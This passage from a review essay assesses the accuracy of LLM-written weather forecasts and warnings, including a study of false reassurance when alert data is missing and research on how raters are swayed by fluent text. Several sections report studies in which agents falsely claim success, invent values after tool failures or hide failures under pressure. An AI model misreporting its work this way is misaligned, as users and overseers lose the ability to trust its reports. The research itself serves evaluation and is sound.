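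Its scoring method is still useful. An LLM reduces each report to a list of claims, so that "temperatures rebound" and "increasing temperatures" count as the same claim, and a program compares the generated report's list with the forecaster's. The resulting F1 score combines the share of the generated report's claims that match the forecaster's with the share of the forecaster's claims that appear in the generated report. A score of 1 is perfect. Correcting the lists by hand changed the scores by about 0.01 at most.

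The best version of *WeatherSyn* scored 0.59 on 1,292 reports from 2022. The researchers say that it beats all the commercial models they tested, but their results show that it outscored GPT-5.2 Thinking (0.49) and not Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.60).

The study also gives a reason to distrust word matching, the method used in the Met Office's Shipping Forecast trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.09 for words shared with the forecasters' text and 0.51 for agreement with its claims. A model trained on an older weather dataset scored higher for shared words (0.19) but lower for claims (0.36).

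The claim scores don't measure whether a model can choose which topics to cover, because the researchers gave every model a list of topics for each day. When they trained and tested their own model without the list, its topics matched the forecaster's only 16% of the time, and 2% of the time for temperature. With the list, the match was 94%. A program that writes warnings from raw data would have to make this choice itself, for example by deciding that the wind matters more than the rain.

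In October 2023, Lawson, Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues showed charts from two weather models to GPT-4V, one of the first widely available LLMs that accept images, and asked it for a severe storm outlook (*Pixels and Predictions*, 2024). GPT-4V confused the two weather models with each other and described rain in the eastern United States that was not on the charts. It also treated disagreement between the models as a sign of severe weather, when disagreement only makes a forecast less certain.

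The finished outlook still looked much like the official one, except that it missed an area of thunderstorm risk in the Southeast. A single case can't establish an error rate, and the model is now long out of date. But the case shows that a plausible conclusion can follow from bad reasoning, which checking the conclusion alone would not reveal.

### Errors in five-day forecasts

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, come closer to measuring faithfulness, because their models received a complete forecast. They used five kinds of data that Kasner and Dušek had collected for a 2024 study of open LLMs. In that study, 76–86% of the texts from several small models contained at least one error. This range covers all five kinds of data, including phone specifications and ice hockey results, with no separate rate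 for weather.

In the weather task, a model summarizes a five-day forecast with values several hours apart, taken from the data service OpenWeather. Two LLM judges marked every passage that was incorrect, impossible to check against the data, misleading or otherwise faulty. Three of the researchers did the same for 12 of the 100 forecasts. The table shows the average number of errors per text.

| Model | Judged by GPT-5.1 | Judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judged by people (12 forecasts) |
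|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.76 | – | – |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 2.53 | 3.69 | – |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on general data-to-text examples | 1.86 | 2.40 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, prompted | 6.10 | 7.19 | 3.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on the same general examples | 16.66 | 10.83 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on a larger model's weather texts | 2.01 | 4.33 | 1.67 |

The human figures are lower partly because the researchers chose the 12 forecasts to cover every type of error, and preferred ones where the large model had made few errors. Even so, the human and LLM figures both show that size and training make a large difference. General training did not help the small model, whose texts became six times as long.

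A sample forecast for Goulding, Florida, from the best small model illustrates these errors. The data for 3 January showed 7.77°C and moderate rain at noon, then 7.46°C and overcast skies at 6 pm. The text assigned the second reading to "the following day". For 7 January it forecast heavy rain and 17.19°C, but all four readings for that day showed overcast skies and temperatures no higher than 16.6°C. Both sentences are fluent, and a reader without the data could not have found either mistake.

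These figures exclude omissions, which the researchers told the judges to ignore. The researchers measured coverage separately, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means the text includes 40–70% of the important content. The trained 32B model made fewer errors than any other open model in the table, but it scored 2.76 for coverage on weather, so it left out perhaps half of the important content. It scored better on the other four kinds of data.

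Across all five kinds, GPT-4.1 made 0.68 errors per text, of which 0.47 were statements that the data neither supported nor contradicted. Most of the small prompted model's errors were contradictions. If this pattern holds for newer models, more of the remaining errors will be like the hail in Galicia, where it takes an expert to decide whether there is an error.

### Messages written as warnings

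*CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of warnings. It uses descriptions of nearly 18,000 emergencies of 13 kinds, mostly from an archive of US public alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. GPT-4o-mini turned each description into a list of events, then wrote a warning of up to 300 characters for each event, with instructions on tone and with official advice on what people should do.

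Two experts in crisis communication reviewed 1,000 of the warnings. They found wrong advice in five (0.5%) and made small changes to 38 others, such as shortening "loud explosion" to "explosion". They also flagged 19 hurricane and tornado messages in which the model had added correct advice that was not in the official guidance.

The 0.5% is encouraging, but it comes from experts looking for problematic messages and does not measure factual errors. The researchers do not report comparing each message with the original alert. Even the event lists are unreliable, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes filled gaps in the descriptions of attacks with invented steps. The researchers kept these steps because their task did not need strictly factual reporting, and they acknowledge that they did little analysis of factual accuracy.

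Some of the study's comparison messages contain the kinds of error that the review may have missed. These messages come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model prompted without further training. For a heat alert covering six counties in Nebraska and Iowa, the model named Omaha and Council Bluffs in the headline, although neither city is in those counties. It also reported a heat index of 109, a measure of how hot the air feels, as a temperature.

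For a hurricane, the event list included gusts of up to 85 mph that could increase to over 110 mph. One version of the message gave winds of "up to 110 mph", which turned a minimum into a maximum, much as the invented rainfall warning turned a range into "up to 60 mm". Another version gave gusts of "over 85 mph", which turned a maximum into a minimum.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write three deliberately flawed versions of every warning. One has a sensational tone but correct advice. Another is calm but gives flawed advice that would sound plausible to a casual reader. The third has both faults. One flawed version, for ground saturated by weeks of rain in western Washington, advises people to get ready to drive away if they see a flood approaching. When people with the official guidance in front of them compared a calm but flawed message with a good one, they preferred the flawed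 advice in about 7% of cases.

The researchers used these pairs to train an automatic post-editor, a model that rewrites a flawed warning into a better one. They scored messages by how close they were in meaning to the good version, with 1 meaning identical. Editing raised the score from 0.695 to 0.747 for calm messages with bad advice, and from 0.619 to 0.736 for messages with both faults. An untrained editor made both kinds worse. An LLM judge also rated the edited messages above the flawed ones in 85% of comparisons on advice and 94% on tone.

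This does not show that the post-editor can correct a misstated forecast. It receives only the message, not the list of events, so it cannot detect when the message names the wrong place. The researchers also did not ask for flawed versions with the wrong place, time or wind speed, so it had no examples of such errors to learn from. The post-editor might make a wrong warning more convincing by giving it a calmer tone.

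Closeness to the good version is a questionable goal. The good message for the heat alert in Nebraska and Iowa names no place, although the instructions required a clear location, so an editor that added the counties could lose points.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The error rates in these studies all measure different things, so they don't establish that AI writes warnings more reliably than routine forecasts. For example, experts found wrong advice in 0.5% of the warnings, while the Galician model made inadmissible additions in up to 12.5% of its texts.

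| Study | Kind of text | What it counts | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| González-Corbelle and colleagues | Routine forecasts | Sky conditions missing from the text or from the table | A word-matching program, then a meteorologist |
| *AFDBench* | Routine technical discussions | Matching numbers and vocabulary; temperature, wind and pressure | A program |
| Zheng and colleagues | Routine reports | Claims that match a forecaster's | An LLM, with human corrections |
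| Song and colleagues | Routine forecasts | Faulty passages, without omissions | Two LLMs and three researchers |
| Gonella and colleagues | Warnings | Messages that need correction | Two crisis communication experts |

The invented rainfall warning departs from the record in seven ways. A study that counts faulty texts would count it as one. Under a rule that ignores omissions, it would have about six errors. A detector that only checks whether rain appears in both the text and the data would find none.

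Even within one study, the ranking of models can depend on the judge. On the weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 found fewer errors per text from the small model trained on a larger one's output than from the prompted 32B model (2.01 against 2.53), while Gemini 2.5 Pro found more (4.33 against 3.69). In the same 48 weather texts, GPT-5.1 marked 20 statements as impossible to check and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 1 as impossible to check and 57 as misleading.

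The studies also use different models and data. A table of 96 sky conditions gives a program fewer chances to make errors than five days of temperatures, winds and rainfall. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well make fewer errors. A fair ranking would need every model to write from the same records, with the same people judging the text by the same rules.

Studies of this kind are good for counting errors against known data and for comparing models or training methods under the same conditions. They cannot measure harm, because nobody in these tests had to act on a forecast. A slightly wrong temperature and heavy rain on the wrong day each count as one error, but the harm either would do depends on whether people believe the text, whether they have another source, and what they had planned that day.

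## Tests of what assistants say when alert data is missing

The models in those tests had weather data to write from, but a chat or voice assistant may have no official alerts, either because its developer never connected it to them or because the connection failed. If it describes a calm evening while a flood warning is active, its text doesn't contradict its input, so a tester can find the error only by comparing the text with the alert the assistant never received.

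*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, by the independent researcher Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen, tests what assistants say when alert data is missing. The study grew out of an incident during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, when Fadurudeen was comparing Stormwise, a preparedness assistant he had built, with a version that was given only the season and the current weather. The second version said there were no active alerts, when the US weather service had issued two. Fadurudeen calls this false reassurance, which he defines as text suggesting that there is no alert or danger while an official alert is active.

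### Replaying real alerts

When a user names a place, Stormwise looks up the current weather and any active alerts there and passes them to an LLM (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the study). The LLM has to fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", steps to take and its reasoning. It receives each alert's headline, event name, severity, urgency and area, but not the full description or the official instructions.

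Fadurudeen recorded alerts and weather conditions from 19 to 23 October 2026 so that every version of the assistant could be tested on the same situations. The set has 69 US cases with an active alert, 32 US controls without one, and 16 cases outside the United States. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the period, so the set probably has too few short-lived warnings. A later study could probably recover the missing alerts, though Fadurudeen treats the gap as permanent. The National Weather Service keeps a week of past alerts online and refers people to an official archive for older ones.

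Each case went through five versions of the assistant:

- The production system had the alerts and Stormwise's normal instructions. One sentence in these covers days without alerts, and tells the model to say so plainly and not to invent urgency.
- The second version had the same alerts but a neutral prompt without that sentence. Its form also lacked a sample answer, "no active alerts right now", which the model might have copied.
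- The third had the neutral prompt and no alerts.
- The fourth was the same as the third, plus an instruction to disclose that it could not see live alerts and to point to official sources.
- The last was a bare question about how to prepare in the named place.

| Version | False reassurance during alerts | Any alarm on quiet controls | Moderate alarm or higher on quiet controls |
|---|---|---|---|
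| Production system | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 1 of 32 (3.1%) |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |
| No alerts, told to disclose | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 (100%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |
| Bare question | 0 of 69 | – | – |

The zero for the bare question means little, because the model replied every time by asking what the user was preparing for. The production system has only 66 cases because three calls failed, probably by reaching the length limit for an answer. A user would have received no guidance from those calls.

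When the alerts were removed from the same 69 cases, 26 responses became falsely reassuring and none changed the other way. The false reassurance was always implicit. The model described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but never repeated the flat denial from Tucson. In another 19 cases it addressed the wrong hazard, and in 7 it played the alert down. It addressed the right hazard in the remaining 17, presumably by working it out from the weather or the location.

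The disclosure instruction did not detectably reduce or increase false reassurance. In nine cases, the answer was falsely reassuring only without the instruction, and in 14 only with it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40).

### Alarm on quiet days

With real alerts and a neutral prompt, the model never gave false reassurance, but it raised an alarm on 87.5% of the quiet controls. The study counts any severity other than "none" as an alarm. Of the 28 alarms, 27 were "minor" and one was "moderate", so the model was much less alarmist than the 87.5% suggests. "Minor" may be a fair description of a chilly, windy day, and the neutral prompt gave no instructions for days without alerts.

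Without alert data, the model chose "moderate" for nearly half of the quiet controls and gave false reassurance during more than a third of the real alerts. An assistant that errs this often in both directions is mostly guessing. The study did not test whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

Fadurudeen then preregistered a prediction about the production system's sentence on days without alerts. Adding only this sentence to the sparse neutral prompt cut alarms on quiet controls from 28 of 32 to 10. Removing it from the production system raised them only from 0 to 1, a difference that chance could explain. Something else in the production instructions or form must also prevent false alarms, but the study did not identify it. A developer who deleted the sentence from the full prompt and saw no change could wrongly conclude that it has no effect in any prompt.

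### How the measurements misled

In a pilot with 16 cases, the version told to disclose missing alert data gave no false reassurance. The paper attributes this to the small sample, since zero errors in 16 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. But the full study found a false reassurance rate of 44.9%, and at that rate the chance of seeing no errors in 16 independent cases is about 1 in 14,000. The pilot probably also had easier cases or a measure that missed errors.

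A program that searched responses for word patterns also gave misleading results. It put the rate of false reassurance at 21.7% without the disclosure instruction and 5.8% with it, so the instruction seemed to reduce false reassurance by almost three quarters. Hand labelling showed that the program had caught only 4 of 57 real cases, and that 17 of the 21 responses it flagged were not false reassurance. Most of the misses probably occurred because implicit reassurance has no standard wording.

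The hand labels also have weaknesses. Fadurudeen, who built the system, was the only rater. He hid from himself which version had produced each response, but a response that cites a specific warning reveals its version. Using a yes-or-no label, he first counted 6 of the production system's 66 responses (9.1%) as false reassurance. He then wrote a seven-category scheme that reduced the count to 0. He reasoned that all six responses had named the real hazard and had either minimized it or dealt with it properly.

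The distinction is reasonable, and the paper discloses the change, but a scheme written after the first results can favour the rater's own system. One check is to count responses that play down an alert as false reassurance. The production system then has 3 such failures in 66 responses, the version with alerts and a neutral prompt has 1 in 69, and the two versions without alerts have 33 and 34 in 69. Alert data still reduces false reassurance under this count, but the production system no longer has a perfect score.

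It is unclear how far the results apply to other assistants, because they come from one model, one system and a few days in October. The 69 alert cases cover only 59 separate events, mostly coastal hazards, floods and poor air quality. Tornado, tropical, heat and fire alerts are almost absent, and no alert had the highest severity rating. Nobody scored the quality of the advice, so a response could acknowledge a flood warning, recommend something dangerous and still pass.

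### Why an instruction helped in another study

A similar instruction worked much better in a study of failures in tools, the outside programs and data sources a model can use. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, such as a web page that would not load or a missing attachment. The models answered under three sets of instructions. The baseline asked only for an accurate and helpful response. The transparency instruction also told models to disclose the problem and not to claim anything they had not observed. The "evidence contract" required separate entries for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

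| Share of responses | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful to the user | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

In the first three models tested, 85% of baseline responses falsely claimed success when the user demanded a definite choice. The rate was also high when the user asked the model to hide the failure, but near zero for neutral requests. The transparency instruction therefore mainly helped models resist pressure to misreport a failure they could see. The replay involved a different kind of mistake, since nobody pressured the model and it had no error message to report.

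Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found evidence that instructing models to be honest about missing data helps only when the gap is obvious. They told four models to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. When a tool explicitly denied access to a file, the instruction cut invented answers from 15% to 6%. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, the rate went from 38% to 40%.

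But this can't fully explain the replay, because the disclosure instruction stated that the model could not see live alerts. Only 12 of the 69 responses received the "disclosure" label, which took priority over "false reassurance", so in most cases the model apparently did not follow the instruction. The form may be part of the cause. It requires a severity from "none" to "extreme" and has no "unknown" option, so even a model that takes the missing data into account has to choose one. The study did not test a form with an "unknown" option.

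Two results make this explanation plausible. The evidence contract, which has an entry for limitations, did far better than the general instruction. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had models write either "OK" or "FAILED" about the tool's result before answering. Responses that invented a value or gave a false reason for withholding one fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. When the tool reported its own failure, there were no such responses under the same basic prompt. Neither study proves the point for weather assistants. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording and the layout together, while Sethi and colleagues mainly tested one model, which always had a tool result to inspect.

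The choice of model could also explain some of the difference. The transparency instruction reduced false claims of success from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. Because the replay used only one model, it could have shown a large benefit or almost none depending on which model that was. Zhu and colleagues included no tasks with working tools, so they could not tell whether the evidence contract leads models to report failures that did not happen. The replay does test for a comparable error, using its quiet controls.

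### When the model does not look

An assistant can also have access to alerts and never look them up. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a tool and 250 that did not, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools worked, but returned values that differed from what a model might remember, so an answer from memory would be wrong. An automatic classifier and two LLM judges decided whether each model had used the tools properly.

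The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly in 86% of the tasks that required one. In most of the rest, it did not call the tool. The 19 models made no valid call in 12% to 29% of these tasks. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool in 78% of the tasks that required none, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, never did. Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, sometimes presented plausible values as if quoting a tool they had not called. A weather assistant that did this could attribute an all-clear to the weather service without having contacted it.

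None of Soni's tasks involved weather, so these rates do not predict how often an assistant would skip an alert lookup. But they do suggest that the replay's good results may not apply to assistants that let the model decide whether to look, because Stormwise's code fetches the alerts before the model starts writing. Such an assistant could skip the lookup and give false reassurance even when the alert service is working.

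### "No alert found" and "alerts not checked"

An assistant can truthfully report that there are no active alerts only if it has searched for them in the right place and found none. If the search failed or never happened, the assistant has no basis for that report, even if the day turns out to be quiet. Fadurudeen recommends that assistants distinguish between "no alert found" and "alerts not checked", and tell the user which applies. Stormwise already does something similar for places outside the United States by telling the model that the location is unsupported instead of passing it an empty list.

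The model often cannot tell on its own whether an alert search failed or found no alerts. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models tool results that were marked as successful but were empty, incomplete or garbled. In 57% of the valid responses, the models presented these as genuine results, for example by reporting that no data existed. This standard is strict, because an alert search also normally returns an empty list when there are no alerts. If a failed search returns the same list, even a perfect model cannot tell the difference, so the software has to record whether the search worked.

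*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that some commercial data services return an empty result, marked as successful, when they do not recognize a search term. In tests with such services, models received 94 empty results and told the user in 41% of those cases that nothing matching existed. If an alert service treated an unknown area code this way, an assistant could report "no alerts" for a county it had never searched.

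Even sample code can confuse a failed request with an absence of alerts. Model Context Protocol's tutorial *Build an MCP server* uses US weather alerts as its example. The protocol is a standard way of connecting LLMs to outside data, and Stormwise also uses it. If the request fails, the Python version of the example sends the model the message "Unable to fetch alerts or no alerts found." The TypeScript version has separate messages for the two cases, but it requests alerts from an address that, according to the National Weather Service, holds everything issued in the past seven days, and it labels them all "Active alerts". It could therefore present an expired warning as current.

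The Python version also drops the field that marks an alert as real or as a test. An early version of Fadurudeen's dataset included ten tsunami cases, all of them nationwide test messages. He noticed only because the model identified one as a test. He removed them from the study, but the production version of Stormwise did not check the field either, so it could still tell a user to prepare for a tsunami when the alert was only a test.

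## Experiments on how fluency and confidence affect human raters

People who rate AI-written text for researchers often have little but the wording to judge it by, like someone who gets a tsunami alert on their phone and cannot see the field that marks it as a test. Even when raters have the data, checking a figure against a table takes longer than noticing a clumsy sentence. They may therefore show fluency bias, the tendency to judge a text more accurate because it reads well. If they do, studies that rely on their ratings will miss the most errors in the best-written texts.

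### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency". Their experiments usually vary it by changing something unrelated to whether a statement is true. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". The students judged a statement true more often when its text was red or blue, which stood out against the white screen, than when it was green, yellow or light blue.

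Making text easier to read has a small effect on how true it seems. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) compared this effect with that of having met an idea before. Participants read 28 trivia statements and later saw 56, half of them new and half reworded versions of the earlier ones. Some of the 56 had high contrast with the background and others had low contrast. The 132 people who rated truth on a scale from 1 to 6 gave the high-contrast statements an average of 4.36 and the low-contrast ones 4.26. Repetition had a larger effect, with averages of 4.52 for familiar content and 4.09 for new. The effect sizes (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) were 0.06 for contrast and 0.23 for repetition. A second experiment with 102 people found larger differences, of 0.24 points for contrast and 0.82 for repetition.

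Even the small effect of contrast on truth judgments is in doubt. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. Combined with earlier studies, these results made the effect look less robust than psychologists had thought. However, *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes how Unkelbach replicated the effect and also reversed it. After a practice session in which hard-to-read statements tended to be true, participants trusted such statements more. People may rely on ease of reading because, in their experience, easy-to-read statements are usually true, in which case they can learn otherwise.

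Rhyme is a little closer to good prose than text colour is, and the review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* includes an experiment in which people judged rhymed sayings more accurate than unrhymed ones. It also reports that people were less willing to follow exercise instructions in an unclear font, which is a reason not to make text harder to read on purpose. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) found that such fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved, although some psychologists had hoped they would make people think more carefully. The paper pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. An agency would probably gain nothing by giving its checkers a draft in a harder-to-read font.

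The halo effect may matter more than legibility in ratings of AI-written text. People's overall impression of a text influences how they judge its separate qualities, so someone who likes a forecast also rates its accuracy highly. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that researchers who evaluate LLMs have largely ignored this effect. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine measured factual correctness and completeness by asking people for a rating on a scale. Their position paper reports no experiment, but it sensibly recommends splitting a text into single facts and having people check each one.

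### Forecasts that readers preferred to experts'

In an early study of how readers respond to well-written computer text, Reiter, Sripada and colleagues evaluated SumTime-Mousam, a program that writes marine forecasts. They had 73 readers of marine forecasts compare texts by forecasters, texts by the program, and hybrids in which a forecaster chose the content and the program chose the words. The readers preferred the program's texts to the forecasters', partly because of the program's choice of words. Because a hybrid reports the same content as the forecaster's text, any preference between those two must come from the wording.

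In *Probabilistic Generation of Weather Forecast Texts*, Belz used the same collection of North Sea forecasts to train generators to choose between alternative wordings. The best one always took the most probable option. Another chose at random, with more probable options coming up more often. Readers with experience of marine forecasts rated the results in two experiments.

| Text | Overall quality, 0–5 (9 readers) | Language quality, 1–7 (14 readers) |
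|---|---|---|
| SumTime-Mousam, in hybrid mode | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| Belz's best generator | 3.59 | 4.79 |
| Belz's weighted-random generator | 3.22 | 4.54 |
| Forecasters' texts from the collection | 3.22 | 4.50 |
| Another forecaster | 3.03 | – |

The gap between the best generator and the forecasters was not statistically significant in either experiment. Belz argues that the two experiments together are evidence that readers thought the generated texts were better. That is fair, but the evidence is weak because it comes from 23 readers answering two different questions.

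Belz prints the texts for one day, 5 October 2000, when the wind in the data dropped to a variable 4–8 knots at midnight. The forecaster wrote "by late evening". SumTime-Mousam gave the exact time but loosened the speed to "10 or less". The weighted-random generator left out the time, so a boat crew reading its text would not know whether the wind would drop at noon or at midnight. One example cannot show how often that happened, but this generator's average scores matched the forecasters' in one experiment and were slightly higher in the other, and raters in neither experiment were asked whether the texts agreed with the data.

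Raters may well have given the generated texts high scores because the wording really was clearer. Unlike a group of forecasters, a program can use each time phrase in only one sense, so readers have less to guess. The programs in Belz's experiments also had few chances to misstate the forecast, because people had already selected their content. The results therefore show that generated wording can be good, but not whether good wording hides errors. Testing that would require texts with known errors, written in more than one style.

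### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran a test of this kind. They had LLMs write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added an instruction, hidden from the raters, that changed the manner of writing:

- For low assertiveness, the model was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic.
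- For high assertiveness, it was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable.
- For low complexity, it was to use short words, as if talking to a child.
- For high complexity, it was to use long words and technical terms, as an expert might.

Separate groups of online workers scored the texts' quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex the texts were. Together they covered 1,500 texts. Telling a model to sound confident might also change how many errors it actually makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and used their own counts as an estimate of the truth.

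The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer "inconsistencies", places where a text misrepresents information in the request. Both gaps grew when the text was assertive and shrank when it was cautious. The cautious texts had fewer factual errors than the ordinary ones by the researchers' count, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but the workers thought they had more. Complex language had no such effect on the workers' estimates of factual errors, even though the researchers found fewer in complex texts.

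The study also found what looks like a halo effect. In an earlier round with 900 texts, the researchers mixed in some that the same model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant, but that made their facts no less true, and the researchers had told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and let it guide their answers to every question.

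Developers train LLMs on people's preferences, so these biases can carry over into the models. A factual error or an inconsistency lowered a text's overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. Scores for quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, though better texts may simply be more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from comparing a few models that differ in many other ways.

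The main result has weaknesses too. The researchers knew the hypothesis and could recognize the assertive texts, so they may have looked harder for errors in them. Each instruction also produced a new text, so no claim appeared in both a cautious and an assertive version. Finally, the models date from 2023. The finding is about people, so it is more likely to last than a finding about those models, but it needs repeating with text from current LLMs.

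In a forecast, a hedge is often part of the information. If the source forecast gives a 30% chance of more than 80 mm, "more than 80 mm may fall" is faithful and "more than 80 mm will fall" is a factual error. A rater who prefers the more confident sentence is rewarding the error. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines this kind of change in scientific findings rewritten by LLMs. Its participants compared a human-written finding with an LLM's version of the same claim, without knowing which was which, and judged which conveyed the claim more confidently. This design improves on changing the whole text because it keeps the underlying claim the same. But participants judged how confident the text sounded, not whether they believed it, and people who receive a warning don't see two versions side by side.

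### Scoring style and substance separately

Raters can judge style and substance separately if the task helps them to. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) collected answers from seven LLMs to 300 questions about climate change in 2023. Three people with a relevant education rated each answer on four qualities of presentation and four of content. To help them, GPT-4 wrote a critique of the answer for each quality and, for content, quoted Wikipedia passages relevant to the answer's main points.

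On a follow-up set of answers, GPT-4 scored 4.34 for clarity, 3.77 for accuracy, 2.73 for how it conveyed uncertainty and 2.72 for completeness. An LLM that writes clearly but leaves out the uncertainty would produce poor hazard warnings. The ranking of models also depended on which quality was rated. ChatGPT ranked first on every quality of presentation except tone, but between fourth and last on the qualities of content.

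The content scores were low partly because the prompt asked for three or four sentences, which makes it hard to be complete. The critiques also directed raters, as intended, to faults they might have missed alone, so a different critic could have produced a different gap. When the researchers described the eight qualities in the prompt, GPT-4's scores rose to 2.97 for completeness and 2.92 for uncertainty, while clarity fell to 4.24. If that trade-off holds for warnings, a more faithful text may read slightly worse, and a rater who gives a single overall score could mark it down.

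### Small errors and warning labels

A reader with no source to consult can still catch an error that sounds absurd. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured how the size of an error affects people's judgments of accuracy. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general questions correctly, then produce two false versions of each answer. For example, where the correct answer was "white", the minor hallucination was "pale violet hue" and the major one was a brilliant neon green that space agencies were keeping secret. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind. On average, they rated the correct answers highest, followed by the minor hallucinations and then the major ones.

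Half of the participants also saw a label saying that responses might contain inaccurate information. The label lowered their ratings of both kinds of false answer and had no significant effect on their ratings of correct ones, as a label should, but the effect was tiny. On the effect-size scale that gave 0.23 for repetition in Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the kind of answer was 0.59, and the label's extra effect on false answers was 0.01. Participants who saw the label disliked more content but shared just as much. Another randomized trial, cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), reports a more negative result in its title, "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail".

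Most errors in a hazard warning would be as small as the minor hallucinations in this experiment, or smaller. Those hallucinations sometimes came with a clue, such as an added "surprisingly", and common knowledge was enough to expose many of them. But if a warning says rain will be "easing by midnight" when the forecast has it lasting until 3 am, the wording gives no clue and general knowledge won't reveal the error.

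All three of these studies used models that are now outdated, and research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly shifted from how people rate texts to how they rely on them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes experiments by other researchers. In one, an LLM's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong, while showing sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. In another, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because they could not tell which answers with the same score were right. A warning system would have the same problem, since an emergency manager could not tell from a "95% reliable" label which of 20 drafts has the wrong county.

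*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes the experiment closest to an office drafting alerts. In it, 77 people used an LLM planted with plausible misinformation to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. Those who relied on the LLM too much tended to skip reading the task, copy whole paragraphs, and accept false information even after hesitating over it. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and looked up particular details. The study did not assign people to work one way or the other, so careful reading may be a sign of a careful person rather than what prevents overreliance.

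Interviews and surveys suggest some reasons why people trust a text, though people may not know their own reasons. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, found that encountering a hallucination did not make users distrust LLMs in general. They adjusted their trust to the topic, the risk and their own expertise, and some relied on intuition to spot errors. Intuition is unreliable if it responds to the tone of the text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which had people evaluate LLM answers in three rounds, concludes that evaluators often rely on an overall impression instead of detailed analysis and that users tend to overestimate how reliable the answers are.

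### A measure of the "fluency fallacy"

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, propose a number for this kind of failure. They write about social simulations in which LLMs play the people, and they use "fluency fallacy" for an evaluator's inability to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when both come with a fluent justification. The measure is

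FF = 1 − AUC

where AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a valid item chosen at random gets a higher rating than an invalid one, with ties counting as half. Raters who always put valid items higher have an FF of 0. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything above that means that the ratings point the wrong way.

The same calculation works for forecasts. Suppose that a rater gives three accurate texts 5, 4 and 4 and three inaccurate ones 5, 4 and 3. There are nine ways to pair an accurate text with an inaccurate one:

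| | Inaccurate, rated 5 | Inaccurate, rated 4 | Inaccurate, rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, rated 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate, rated 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accurate, rated 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The entries add up to 5.5, so this rater's AUC is 5.5 ÷ 9, or about 0.61, which is only a little better than chance. FF is about 0.39.

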